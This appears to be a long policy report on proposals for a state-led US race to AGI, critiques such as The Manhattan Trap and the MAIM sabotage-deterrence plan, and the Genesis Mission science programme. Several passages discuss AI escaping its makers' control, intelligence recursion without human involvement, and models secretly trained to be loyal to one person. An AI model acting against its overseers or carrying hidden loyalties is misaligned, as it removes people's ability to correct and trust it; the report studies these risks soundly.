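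The AI companies were competing rather than building one AI together, and they used many of their chips to serve customers instead of training new models. So a federal budget of $122 billion could pay for a training run that no single company would attempt. But the government would have to buy chips in a market where the companies were already spending several times as much, and its purchases would push up prices.

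### What federal money could add

The Harrises expected the big technology companies to spend $300 billion in 2025, and they did not think the government could pay for everything even that year. They proposed that investors keep paying to make AI more capable, in return for profits from any products that were safe to sell. The government would pay for security, safety research and oversight, which bring investors little return.

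This depends on investors remaining willing to fund AI. Four of the five companies spent more than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that worries about AI spending helped cut the value of technology shares by $1 trillion in a day. If the private money ran out, a federal budget would matter much more. There was no sign of that yet. In *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, Stanciuc (2026) reports commitments worth four times what three years at the Apollo-era share would cost.

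The government can help more with land and power. New gas plants were taking five to seven years to build, and energy specialists told the Harrises that this could fall to just over two years without permit requirements and supply problems. The president could try to exempt a site from environmental review, and Congress could limit lawsuits against it. A White House official warned the Harrises that such exemptions can be hard to defend in court.

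Priority access to supplies would also help, but only with suppliers subject to American law. Gas turbines had sold out, and a DX rating could move a project up the queue for them. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that high-bandwidth memory was becoming a binding constraint on AI. It would be harder to secure because two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. Washington could bargain with them but couldn't order them to serve an American project first.

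Secrecy would be harder than in 1942. Everyone the Harrises asked agreed that a project using this much electricity could not be hidden from China, so the government would have to protect what was inside the buildings even though China knew where they were. Intelligence agencies know how foreign spies work and have secret information that AI companies cannot buy. The Harrises want the National Security Agency to begin helping the companies immediately, even if the government never starts a national project.

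## Published arguments against a state-led race

Within four months of the Commission's report, three sets of researchers had published arguments against the kind of programme it recommended. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that rivals would sabotage an open bid for dominance. Forethought asks whether one Western AGI project would be better than several, and is the only one of the three to compare a single project closely with continued competition between companies.

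### A race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two premises behind the case for racing: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They then ask how a nuclear-armed rival would behave if both were true.

If AI improved armies gradually, a country a few months behind could keep up, and a country whose nuclear deterrent still worked could accept coming second. Superintelligence is therefore worth racing for only if it arrives suddenly and overcomes nuclear deterrence. But China would have good reason to see a programme with that aim as a threat to its existence. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against American data centres or chip factories before the programme succeeded, hoping to keep the war small.

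Katzke and Futerman reject three ways the United States might avoid this danger. The first is that China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do, but then, they say, the United States has nobody to race. The second is that the project stays secret, but its power use and supply chains would reveal it, as the Harrises' sources also thought. The third is that China expects to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

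A government might want to build AGI before its rival recognizes the technology's importance. Aschenbrenner wanted to start early even though he doubted that China had recognized it yet. But a public report calling for a Manhattan Project is a poor way to keep China from noticing.

If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps pace and the American lead is worth little, but keeping them out gives China more reason to attack.

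Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of losing control of a superintelligence is greater if it would provide a decisive advantage, though they don't estimate how likely that loss is. Nobody could stop an AI that can defeat every army if it began to act against its makers. It would also have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead, which would leave little time to develop and test ways of controlling it. Even if control held, the few people giving the orders would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over China, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

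The severity of a loss of control follows almost directly from the premise. The prediction of war is less certain, because attacking the United States would also put China's survival at risk. The most direct evidence in the paper is a war game about AI in which the countries that were behind regularly started fighting, but players in a game don't face the consequences of a real war.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how a war might start even if nobody planned a first strike. AI is harder for governments to count or measure than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. Some analysts think countermeasures could protect submarines and missile launchers even from a superintelligence, but fear of losing them could still make a government quick to shoot in a crisis. By contrast, the political scientist Sarah Kreps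 argues in her essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

The self-defeating-race argument does not apply to people who reject its first premise. An article in Lawfare argues that military technologies have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and that AI will spread faster still. On this view no country would keep a lead for long, so racing would gain little and a rival would have less reason to panic. The argument also applies only partly to the Commission, which wanted the United States to reach AGI first but never said that AGI would cancel China's nuclear deterrent.

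### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. Many supporters of a race agree that it would be dangerous but think it is unavoidable. They see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

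The paper's payoffs for the United States are below, and China's are the same with the roles reversed. When one country races and the other holds back, the paper lists the two payoffs in the reverse of the usual order. A reader who missed this would conclude that holding back is best even when the rival races, which contradicts the paper's text.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
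| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 2 | 1 |

The United States should hold back if it is sure China will, because 10 is better than 2, and race if it is sure China will race, because 1 is better than 0. Usually it won't be sure, so let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11%. An inspection system could miss a great deal and still provide that much confidence that China is holding back.

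That encouraging result depends on the numbers, which are only illustrative. In the next table, mutual restraint is always worth 10 and holding back while China races is always worth 0.

| What the US government believes | Value of racing alone | Value if both race | Probability of Chinese restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 2 | 1 | 11% |
| Racing alone is nearly as good as mutual restraint | 9 | 1 | 50% |
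| The same, and a two-sided race is tolerable | 9 | 5 | 83% |
| Racing alone is better than mutual restraint | 12 | 1 | None is high enough |
| A two-sided race is worse than falling behind | 2 | −1 | None needed |

The fourth row of the payoff table is the prisoner's dilemma. An official who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control, and that an American victory would be good for the world, could reasonably place the government in that row. The table can't settle whether to race, because people choose its payoffs based on how dangerous they already think superintelligence is.

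Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If Chinese leaders thought AGI was easy to control, they would race, and the best American response would be to race as well. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it might be enough for each government to show the other that it is rational. But in a trust dilemma it is also rational to race against someone who is racing, so a government can't predict what its rival will do just from knowing that the rival is rational.

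The paper includes an example in which racing is the better choice. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will accept the 10% risk. By contrast, Arthur Compton, a leading physicist on the wartime project, thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the first atomic test burning up the atmosphere.

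However, governments don't have to be as selfless as Compton to hold back. The example leaves out war, and if racing also brought a separate chance of catastrophic war above one in nine, racing would be the riskier choice. Racing would also be riskier if an agreement with China cut the 20% to less than 10%.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed model that includes the gap between the two countries, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. They assume racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. If governments consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If the two countries are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than a catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. In intermediate cases, they may need to build trust, or the leader may pause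 while the country behind tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but they expect it to grow as people worry more about losing control.

Supporters of racing make the strong reply that a rival may race anyway. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The original payoff table supports this, since holding back alone is its worst outcome. But the table also gives a government a reason to seek a verified agreement before racing, and the Commission proposed no such attempt.

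Arms control for superintelligence would be difficult to verify. Katzke and Futerman draw on research showing that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the technology isn't part of everyday economic life. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because it would need enormous and visible data centres. This argument is weaker now that AI companies have built many such data centres and can use many of the same chips to serve customers or to train a new model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if companies learned to train models across many sites or with less compute.

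### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* also predicts that rivals would attack, and proposes using that threat as a deterrent. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper combines MAIM with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue groups, and with competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces.

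Before co-writing the paper, Wang and Schmidt had both pressed for competition with China. Wang had published Scale AI's "AI war" advertisement less than two months earlier, and Schmidt had founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, the nonprofit that Kuiken advises. *A Cold War Model for AI* (2025), by Hendrycks and Schmidt, described DeepSeek's R1 as a sign of a dangerous turn in the race and repeated Trump's view that it was a wake-up call. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed an attempt to monopolise superintelligence, but they did not oppose competition over chips, weapons and economic growth, from which Scale AI could still profit.

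Hendrycks and his co-authors consider the most likely path to superintelligence to be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs design their own successors with no people involved. In their account, if US spies learned that a Chinese company had started one, Washington would first warn Beijing. If the work continued, American agencies might secretly corrupt a training run, then launch an open cyberattack and eventually bomb the data centre. The last steps could include attacks on targets unrelated to AI. China could back down at any point, and ideally it would never start the work because it expected this response. China would threaten American projects in the same way.

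To make such a system safer, both countries would agree on which activities could provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors in. They would also avoid making their AI projects too hard to sabotage, which conflicts with the guarded site that Aschenbrenner and the Harrises wanted. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if frontier projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

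In 1945, no rival could bomb Oak Ridge or Hanford. A modern project would be open to attack for years before it produced anything, so the comparison with the Manhattan Project makes a national AGI programme look safer than it would be.

### Detection, red lines and escalation

For sabotage to deter anyone, each side has to know what the other is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of China buying advanced chips for a national cloud service. American officials might mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack it. They could also miss a real project that depended on a better algorithm instead of more chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, although it was a commercial product that its makers had no reason to hide for long. Closer monitoring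 would help, but a spy who can monitor a rival's research can probably also steal it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, objects to the proposed red line. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that by the time AIs are doing all the research, it may be too late to respond. It also argues that companies would approach that point gradually, and that no single step might seem to justify an attack. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of this shift had arguably begun, since AI coding agents already played a crucial role in building new models.

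MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. A government is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an intelligence recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. American generals, for example, have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

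The comparison is helpful but not very close. Everyone would notice if the US power grid failed, but a company can automate a little more of its research each month without outsiders noticing. Ambiguity can discourage a government from approaching a line, but it works less well if the government doesn't know how close it already is.

Another objection is that sabotage might only slow a project down. A company can restart training from a saved copy, and its chips may be spread across many buildings. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on at a slower pace. A government would probably have to threaten punishment well beyond AI to stop a determined rival, with a much greater risk of war.

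*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, argues that a country that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by a rival. If a government thinks it has a one-in-five chance of avoiding sabotage, stopping means giving up that chance only to save money and avoid the danger of wider attacks. It might carry on because the prize is world dominance.

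Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't have to stop a project completely, because a government that expects sabotage may choose a less dangerous research method or have to spend money on protection. They also argue that the dangers critics describe exist in any race to superintelligence, since rivals would think about sabotage even if nobody had given it a name. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* questions the resemblance to nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that their system would stop a project before it succeeded, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, and so doesn't depend on retaliation.

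*Superintelligence Strategy* is right that the danger exists with or without MAIM, but a formal threat could make it worse. A president who had publicly promised to sabotage an intelligence recursion would be under more pressure to act on a doubtful intelligence report than one who had promised nothing. The case for MAIM is therefore much stronger if inspections come early, but the paper doesn't show how the United States and China would reach that point.

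Other researchers have looked for less threatening ways to prevent a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that a rival has less to gain by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with restraint on both sides. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might convince rivals that it wouldn't use superintelligence to crush them, which could be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. MIRI keeps the threats but would draw the red line much earlier, at large concentrations of chips, which are easier to see.

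### One project or several

Supporters of a national project can also reasonably reply that private racing has the same dangers and less security. China would fear an American superintelligence whether the Pentagon or OpenAI built it, and a company in a hurry can lose control of an AI just as a government can. Companies have also been poor at keeping out spies. Someone could therefore accept nearly everything in *The Manhattan Trap* and still prefer a government project to a race between companies.

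A Forethought research note from December 2024, updated in March 2025, examines whether to merge American companies' AGI work into a single project. A merger would have the benefit of ending the race between the companies, but it would also end some useful competition, since companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulation might reduce the race without a merger.

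A state-led project could increase or reduce the American lead over China. Pooling the country's chips might increase it, and a larger lead would give researchers time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response, perhaps more efficiently. Officials would also find it awkward to announce a long pause after telling Congress that the project was meant to beat China.

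Forethought expects China to speed up and concludes that centralising would probably intensify the race. But earlier in the same note it calls the effect unclear, and it gives no evidence about how Beijing would react.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought sees no reason why the government couldn't secure several companies, though it says it has no special expertise in this. The Harrises also wanted the government to start helping the companies immediately, but judging by how long they expected strong security to take, protecting several companies at once would probably be slow.

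The main argument against a single project is that it could concentrate power. When several companies build advanced AI, each has experts who can recognise and expose misconduct at another. The companies also have to sell good models to stay in business, so people outside the industry get powerful AI. A national project could keep its best models for itself. Someone inside it might train them to be secretly loyal to one person, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover this.

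Congress could require the project to share its models and submit to oversight, but those protections would last only as long as the government wanted them. A company, by contrast, has to keep selling its product to stay in business. Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring its own rules once it became powerful enough. Its best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad", though it stresses that the question is very uncertain.

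The strength of these arguments depends heavily on how the danger of dictatorship compares with the danger of losing control of AI. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, while the researchers the Harrises asked about losing control were typically more worried. Someone who shared their fears might accept a great concentration of power if it ended a reckless race between companies. That would make sense only if the project were more careful than the companies, and the Commission's plan did nothing to ensure this.

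Forethought also disputes Aschenbrenner's view that a government project is inevitable. It argues that rising costs will reduce the number of companies, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue equally and both make a profit. To stop the leader from pulling too far ahead, the government could require it to sell its competitors models built with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. The government can also get what it needs for national security through contracts, as Kuiken expected.

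The design of a project may matter more than the number of projects. Forethought suggests that a central body could train and test the basic models, then let many companies adapt and sell them. It also suggests that companies could keep building their own models but need the body's approval before training a much more capable one. The Commission's recommendation would have allowed either arrangement, or a monopoly with no effective oversight. In January 2026 Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series*, which considers a joint project between governments, but said it didn't plan to continue most of this work.

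## The Genesis Mission order of November 2025

Critics of a state-led race were writing before any such programme existed. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which created the Genesis Mission. The order compared it with the Manhattan Project, but its aim was to speed up scientific research. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which is supposed to give scientists AI models, government data and automated laboratories. Nearly 300 research projects joined in the first year, and the department paid for most of its part from its regular budget.

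### The department's claim to the name

The order compares its effort to the Manhattan Project once, in the first section. In the text published in the Federal Register, Trump calls for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He credits the original project with helping to win the Second World War and providing a basis for the Department of Energy and its national laboratories.

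The Department of Energy descends from the wartime project. Los Alamos is one of its 17 national laboratories, and a branch of the department still looks after American nuclear weapons. That gives the Genesis Mission a better claim to the name than the US-China Commission's programme, which had no agency. But the department's history alone doesn't make a programme a Manhattan Project, since the department also funds research on biofuels and particle physics.

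Other officials used the comparison more loosely. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright cited both the bomb and the Moon landing as times when the country's best minds "answered the call". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, mentioned only the Moon program, calling the mission the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project" (quoted in McKenzie, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, 2025).

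Trump's own wording is fairly careful, since he claims a likeness in urgency and ambition but not in cost, secrecy or command.

### How the platform is supposed to work

The order's main project is the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and laboratory equipment. Trump calls the government's scientific datasets the largest such collection in the world. The department would use them to train "scientific foundation models", which learn from measurements and simulations in a particular field. It would also build AI agents that suggest hypotheses and carry out parts of research.

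Suppose a team wants a magnet that doesn't need a scarce metal. A model trained on materials data suggests a few thousand compounds. An AI agent simulates the most promising ones on a supercomputer, and a robotic laboratory makes and tests the best 20. The results, including the failures, are added to the model's training data before the next round. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science whom Wright chose to lead the mission, calls this a "closed-loop system".

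According to Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, Gil told the House Science Committee in December 2025 that the department had already built some workflows in which supercomputers conduct experiments by themselves and adjust to the results. He also mentioned a project to design substitutes for critical materials from more abundant elements.

The slowest part of the loop limits the rest. If the robots can test only 20 compounds a week, a model that suggests 10,000 a day isn't much better than one that suggests 100, unless its best suggestions are better too. Chips would limit Aschenbrenner's automated AI researchers in the same way. To address the limit on testing, the order has the department review its robotic laboratories and factories.

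None of this requires AGI. The order calls for "domain-specific" models, and a model that predicts how a fusion plasma behaves doesn't need abilities in unrelated fields. Trump also promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", so the mission includes building some AI as well as using it, but he doesn't set a level of general ability for that AI to reach.

### Deadlines and leadership

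The order gives only periods of days, which the table converts into dates.

| Time allowed | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 30 days after receiving the list | 22 February 2026 at the latest | Review it and add other agencies' challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify available federal and industry computing |
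| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| One year, then annually | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president |

Most of these tasks produce a document. The exception is the August demonstration, which the department only had to "seek" to carry out, and only if it had the money. Groves, by contrast, gave his contractors deadlines for working machinery.

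The challenges had to cover six fields, including biotechnology, critical materials, and nuclear fission and fusion. The department published a list of 26 challenges on 12 February 2026. Earlier that month, Gil said that AI wouldn't suit every scientific problem. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying that a suitable problem has "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model gets better at it as the model and its training data grow. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory showed him a nuclear and particle physics model that improved in this way. They had built it using 300 petabytes of data from a particle collider.

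Responsibility for the mission is divided. Wright must carry out the order within his department, while Kratsios provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. Gil can direct work at the national laboratories, but he needs the cooperation of the National Science Foundation (NSF) or an AI company. Groves had more authority over DuPont than Gil has over most of his partners.

Trump could not provide money by executive order. His order makes the work subject to available appropriations in seven places, one covering the whole order and six covering particular tasks. So the department could start at once, but only with money Congress had already approved for it.

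### Compared with the Commission's programme

Trump worked out a good deal of the organisation that the Commission had left open, but he left the funding to Congress.

| | The Commission's recommendation | The Genesis Mission order |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI | Faster scientific discovery |
| Money | Multiyear contracts for AI companies, with no amount given | Whatever Congress provides |
| Priority over supplies | DX rating | None |
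| Secrecy | No specific rules | Security standards and vetting of users, with some open data |
| Control | Left to the executive branch | The energy secretary runs the platform, and partners join by agreement |
| Rival | China | None named |

The order provides for both secrecy and openness. Outside researchers must pass "the highest standards of vetting" before they can use the platform, and some of the platform's data will be classified. But Trump also wants students to take part, asks officials to look for opportunities to work with other countries, and lists publications among the results Wright must report every year.

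Gil seems to prefer openness for most of the science. The day after Trump signed the order, Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued in *Science* that scientists who use AI should open their data, methods and code to "public scrutiny". In August 2026 the department launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative. Weapons work will presumably stay closed. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, asked for information on AI for national security within about a week of the launch.

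The order also addresses who owns what the programme produces, a question the Commission had left open. It requires Wright to set policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments. These policies matter to companies deciding whether to take part. A drug maker, for example, won't bring its best data to a government laboratory if a competitor might get the rights to the resulting drug.

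Gil was more open about the rival. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that he urged Congress at a think-tank event in April to consider how fast "strategic competitors and adversaries", namely China, were moving. In December 2025 he had told the House committee that AI could make work 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than with traditional systems. He said an adversary that adopted it first "won't be 10% better. They'll be 1,000x better".

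That is probably true of some calculations, but not necessarily of science as a whole. A year-long project might spend six months on simulation and six on building and testing. If AI made the simulation 1,000 times faster, the project would still take slightly more than six months, about half the original time. The department's official aim, to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, is much closer to that result than Gil's warning to Congress is.

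### Partners and projects

By December 2025 the department had signed initial agreements with 24 companies interested in working on the mission. It needed them because the laboratories had much less computing than scientists could use, a gap Gil called "massive" at Brookhaven. In February 2026 the department set up a consortium as a single point of contact for outside organisations. It had about 40 members in July and 70 by November, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

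The first awards, in December 2025, totaled $320 million and went mostly to national laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory got $30 million for a group that will build "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will make models and data available to other researchers.

A law passed in July 2025 had already provided $150 million for steps towards "self-improving" models. Zhang describes this money as mainly for cleaning and preparing scientific data, which is much more ordinary work than the intelligence recursion the term may suggest.

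A larger competition opened in March 2026. Teams could apply for a small award of $500,000 to $750,000 or a large one, normally $6 million to $15 million over three years. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy received more than 5,000 applications. According to the department (Department of Energy, 2026), they came from all 50 states. On 22 July the department announced 278 winners, about one in 18 applications.

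MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* lists 168 projects (60%) led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofits. But Stan notes that Kratsios, who was helping to lead the mission, published a report on the same day urging the government to move research money away from universities and towards individual scientists and "AI-ready systems".

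The largest award, $60 million over three years, far exceeded the usual range. It went to Idaho National Laboratory for Prometheus, a project to halve the development time and operating costs of nuclear reactors, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). In October the department added 12 more large awards worth $159 million and six small ones, and put the first year's total at 297 projects.

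In one of the October projects, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a detailed computer copy of its experimental fusion device so that engineers can try out settings before using the real one. In another, a team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models that could help design hardier crops. In a third, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will work on AI that can design and run particle accelerators.

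The mission has nearly 300 separate projects, most of them at universities and on unrelated problems, so it looks little like the single guarded site that Aschenbrenner forecast.

### New money and existing money

In July 2026, Kratsios announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. About 15 agencies had joined by November. There is no sign that Congress had voted a separate $5 billion, so the agencies were presumably promising money from their own budgets.

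Much of the Energy Department's share had come from existing budgets too. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says most of the money came from the department's regular annual budget, including funds for work its Office of Science had paid for before. The department's official notice of the March competition, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), lists seven existing programmes supporting it, including fusion and nuclear physics.

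The sums in the next table overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

| Amount | Date | Source | New money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $265 million | July 2025 | Tax and spending law: $150 million for civilian science, $115 million for nuclear security | Yes, though Congress passed it four months before the order |
| $320 million | December 2025 | The July law and the department's regular budget | Partly; some of the competitions had opened in 2024 |
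| $293 million | March 2026 | Competition run through existing science programmes | Mostly not |
| More than $5 billion | July 2026 | About 15 federal agencies | Mostly existing budgets, as far as anyone can tell |
| $2.5 billion | By November 2026 | Companies | Yes, but as computing, access to models and similar help |
| $1.2 billion | Budget request for 2027 | New AI and quantum office | Would have been, but both chambers rejected the request |
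| About $468 million | November 2026 | Senate committee's draft, across three offices | Not yet law |

*DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (insideHPC, 2025), a version of the department's announcement, confirms the two sources of the December awards. The $265 million is the clearest case of new public money, and it is small. The companies' $2.5 billion is harder to value because most companies set their own prices for computing and access to models. Giving a laboratory $100 million of access at usual prices may cost a company much less than that.

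Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year and all of it was new money, it would be about 4% of the wartime-scale budget of $122 billion. The five companies with the largest AI building plans would spend that much in a little over two days. The mission's budget could fund useful research, but it could not pay for a training run like the one Berg and Ho described.

### The complaint about diverted research funds

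Scientists were worried even before Trump signed the order. On 20 November 2025 the department announced that it was setting up an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, but gave almost no details. The science journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the department would carve the new office out of the Office of Science, which has a budget of $8.2 billion and funds more physical science than any other body in the country. The department also began merging its nuclear and particle physics programmes, which especially worried nuclear physicists because theirs was the smaller programme.

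Almeida (2026) reports that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March 2026 that their programme budgets for the year would fall by about a third. Congress had rejected a proposed 7% cut to the Office of Science and kept its funding fairly steady. Almeida says the missing money went to the Genesis Mission. He was writing on a software company's blog, so his figure needs better support. The general point is plausible, though, because an office with a nearly flat budget has less for other work when it must fund a large new priority.

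In an interview published on 20 November 2026, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as diversion. One of the October awards went to a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that will use AI to speed up calculations in fundamental particle physics. Someone looking at the whole field could say the money stayed in physics, while a physicist who lost a grant to that team and whose experiment has no use for AI could reasonably call it diverted. Comparing each programme's grants before and after the order, with and without the AI projects, would show how much conventional research had lost.

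The administration's other budget proposals made the complaint easier to believe. For 2027 it wanted to cut the Office of Science by 13% while raising the department's overall budget by 2%, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). It also proposed cutting the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. That $4.8 billion annual cut is nearly as large as the agencies' total commitment to the Genesis Mission.

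Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, told Liu that the competition's roughly $300 million was "a good thing to do" but he worried about the NSF, which had funded decades of the research behind today's AI. Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, was enthusiastic about the mission at the December hearing but said the department had cancelled billions of dollars in grants and fired "world-class scientists".

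Ramzanali and Ross both wanted the mission to add to existing research, as did the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), the main lobbying group for the Office of Science. In a September 2026 letter, the coalition asked for $10 billion for the office in 2028, including $400 million more for foundational research and $600 million more for national missions such as Genesis. Its top recommendation was more money for core research in the physical sciences. If Congress agreed, most of the dispute over diversion would disappear, but by December Congress had not even passed a budget for 2027.

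### Gil's first year

Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was making good progress but was "limited by funding". He described it as "a decade-long endeavor" that couldn't succeed on the intended scale "without Congress making it their own". He was on his way to ask Congress for more money, a few weeks before the department's temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December. The Senate committee's draft would give the AI and quantum office less than 40% of what the White House had requested, although the two sums don't cover exactly the same work.

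By then the department had unveiled its platform and chosen its first projects. Gil thought the data still needed a great deal of work, because laboratories had collected much of it in forms that AI models can't easily use. He had told Congress a year earlier that "the data is the heart of the equation" and that people would have to prepare it one field at a time.

It is still unclear how to measure a doubling of scientific productivity. In December 2025 Gil suggested tracking computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists use them. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that his measures include the creation of frontier models for science. Most of these measures would show whether the department had built the tools and whether scientists were using them, but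 not how much more science they were producing. Counting papers wouldn't settle the question either, since AI can make papers easier to write without making them more important.

Gil's other targets are better tests. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that he wanted quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. In September 2026 the department put $215 million towards the quantum target. The fusion target depends on much more than AI, because a company also has to build the plant and sell electricity at a price people will pay.

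Gil said at Brookhaven that "AI is a tool" and that the department was pursuing the mission "not because we're AI lovers" but to do better science.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that "Super Intelligence", or SI, would replace it. He signed the order hours after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders to discuss the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026).

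Trump's reasons had little to do with how capable the technology was. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said in early December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), adding that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Agencies therefore had to start using the term before it had a legal meaning, and some were still saying "AI" in December.

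The Genesis Mission partly replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" (SI) in its vocabulary within weeks. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the programme's main web page, still described an AI platform when the department updated it on 18 September. Three weeks later, the department announced the October awards under the title *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The Berkeley accelerator project will develop an "SI platform", but the San Diego team will train "SI models" in a project whose title still includes "AI Advantage".

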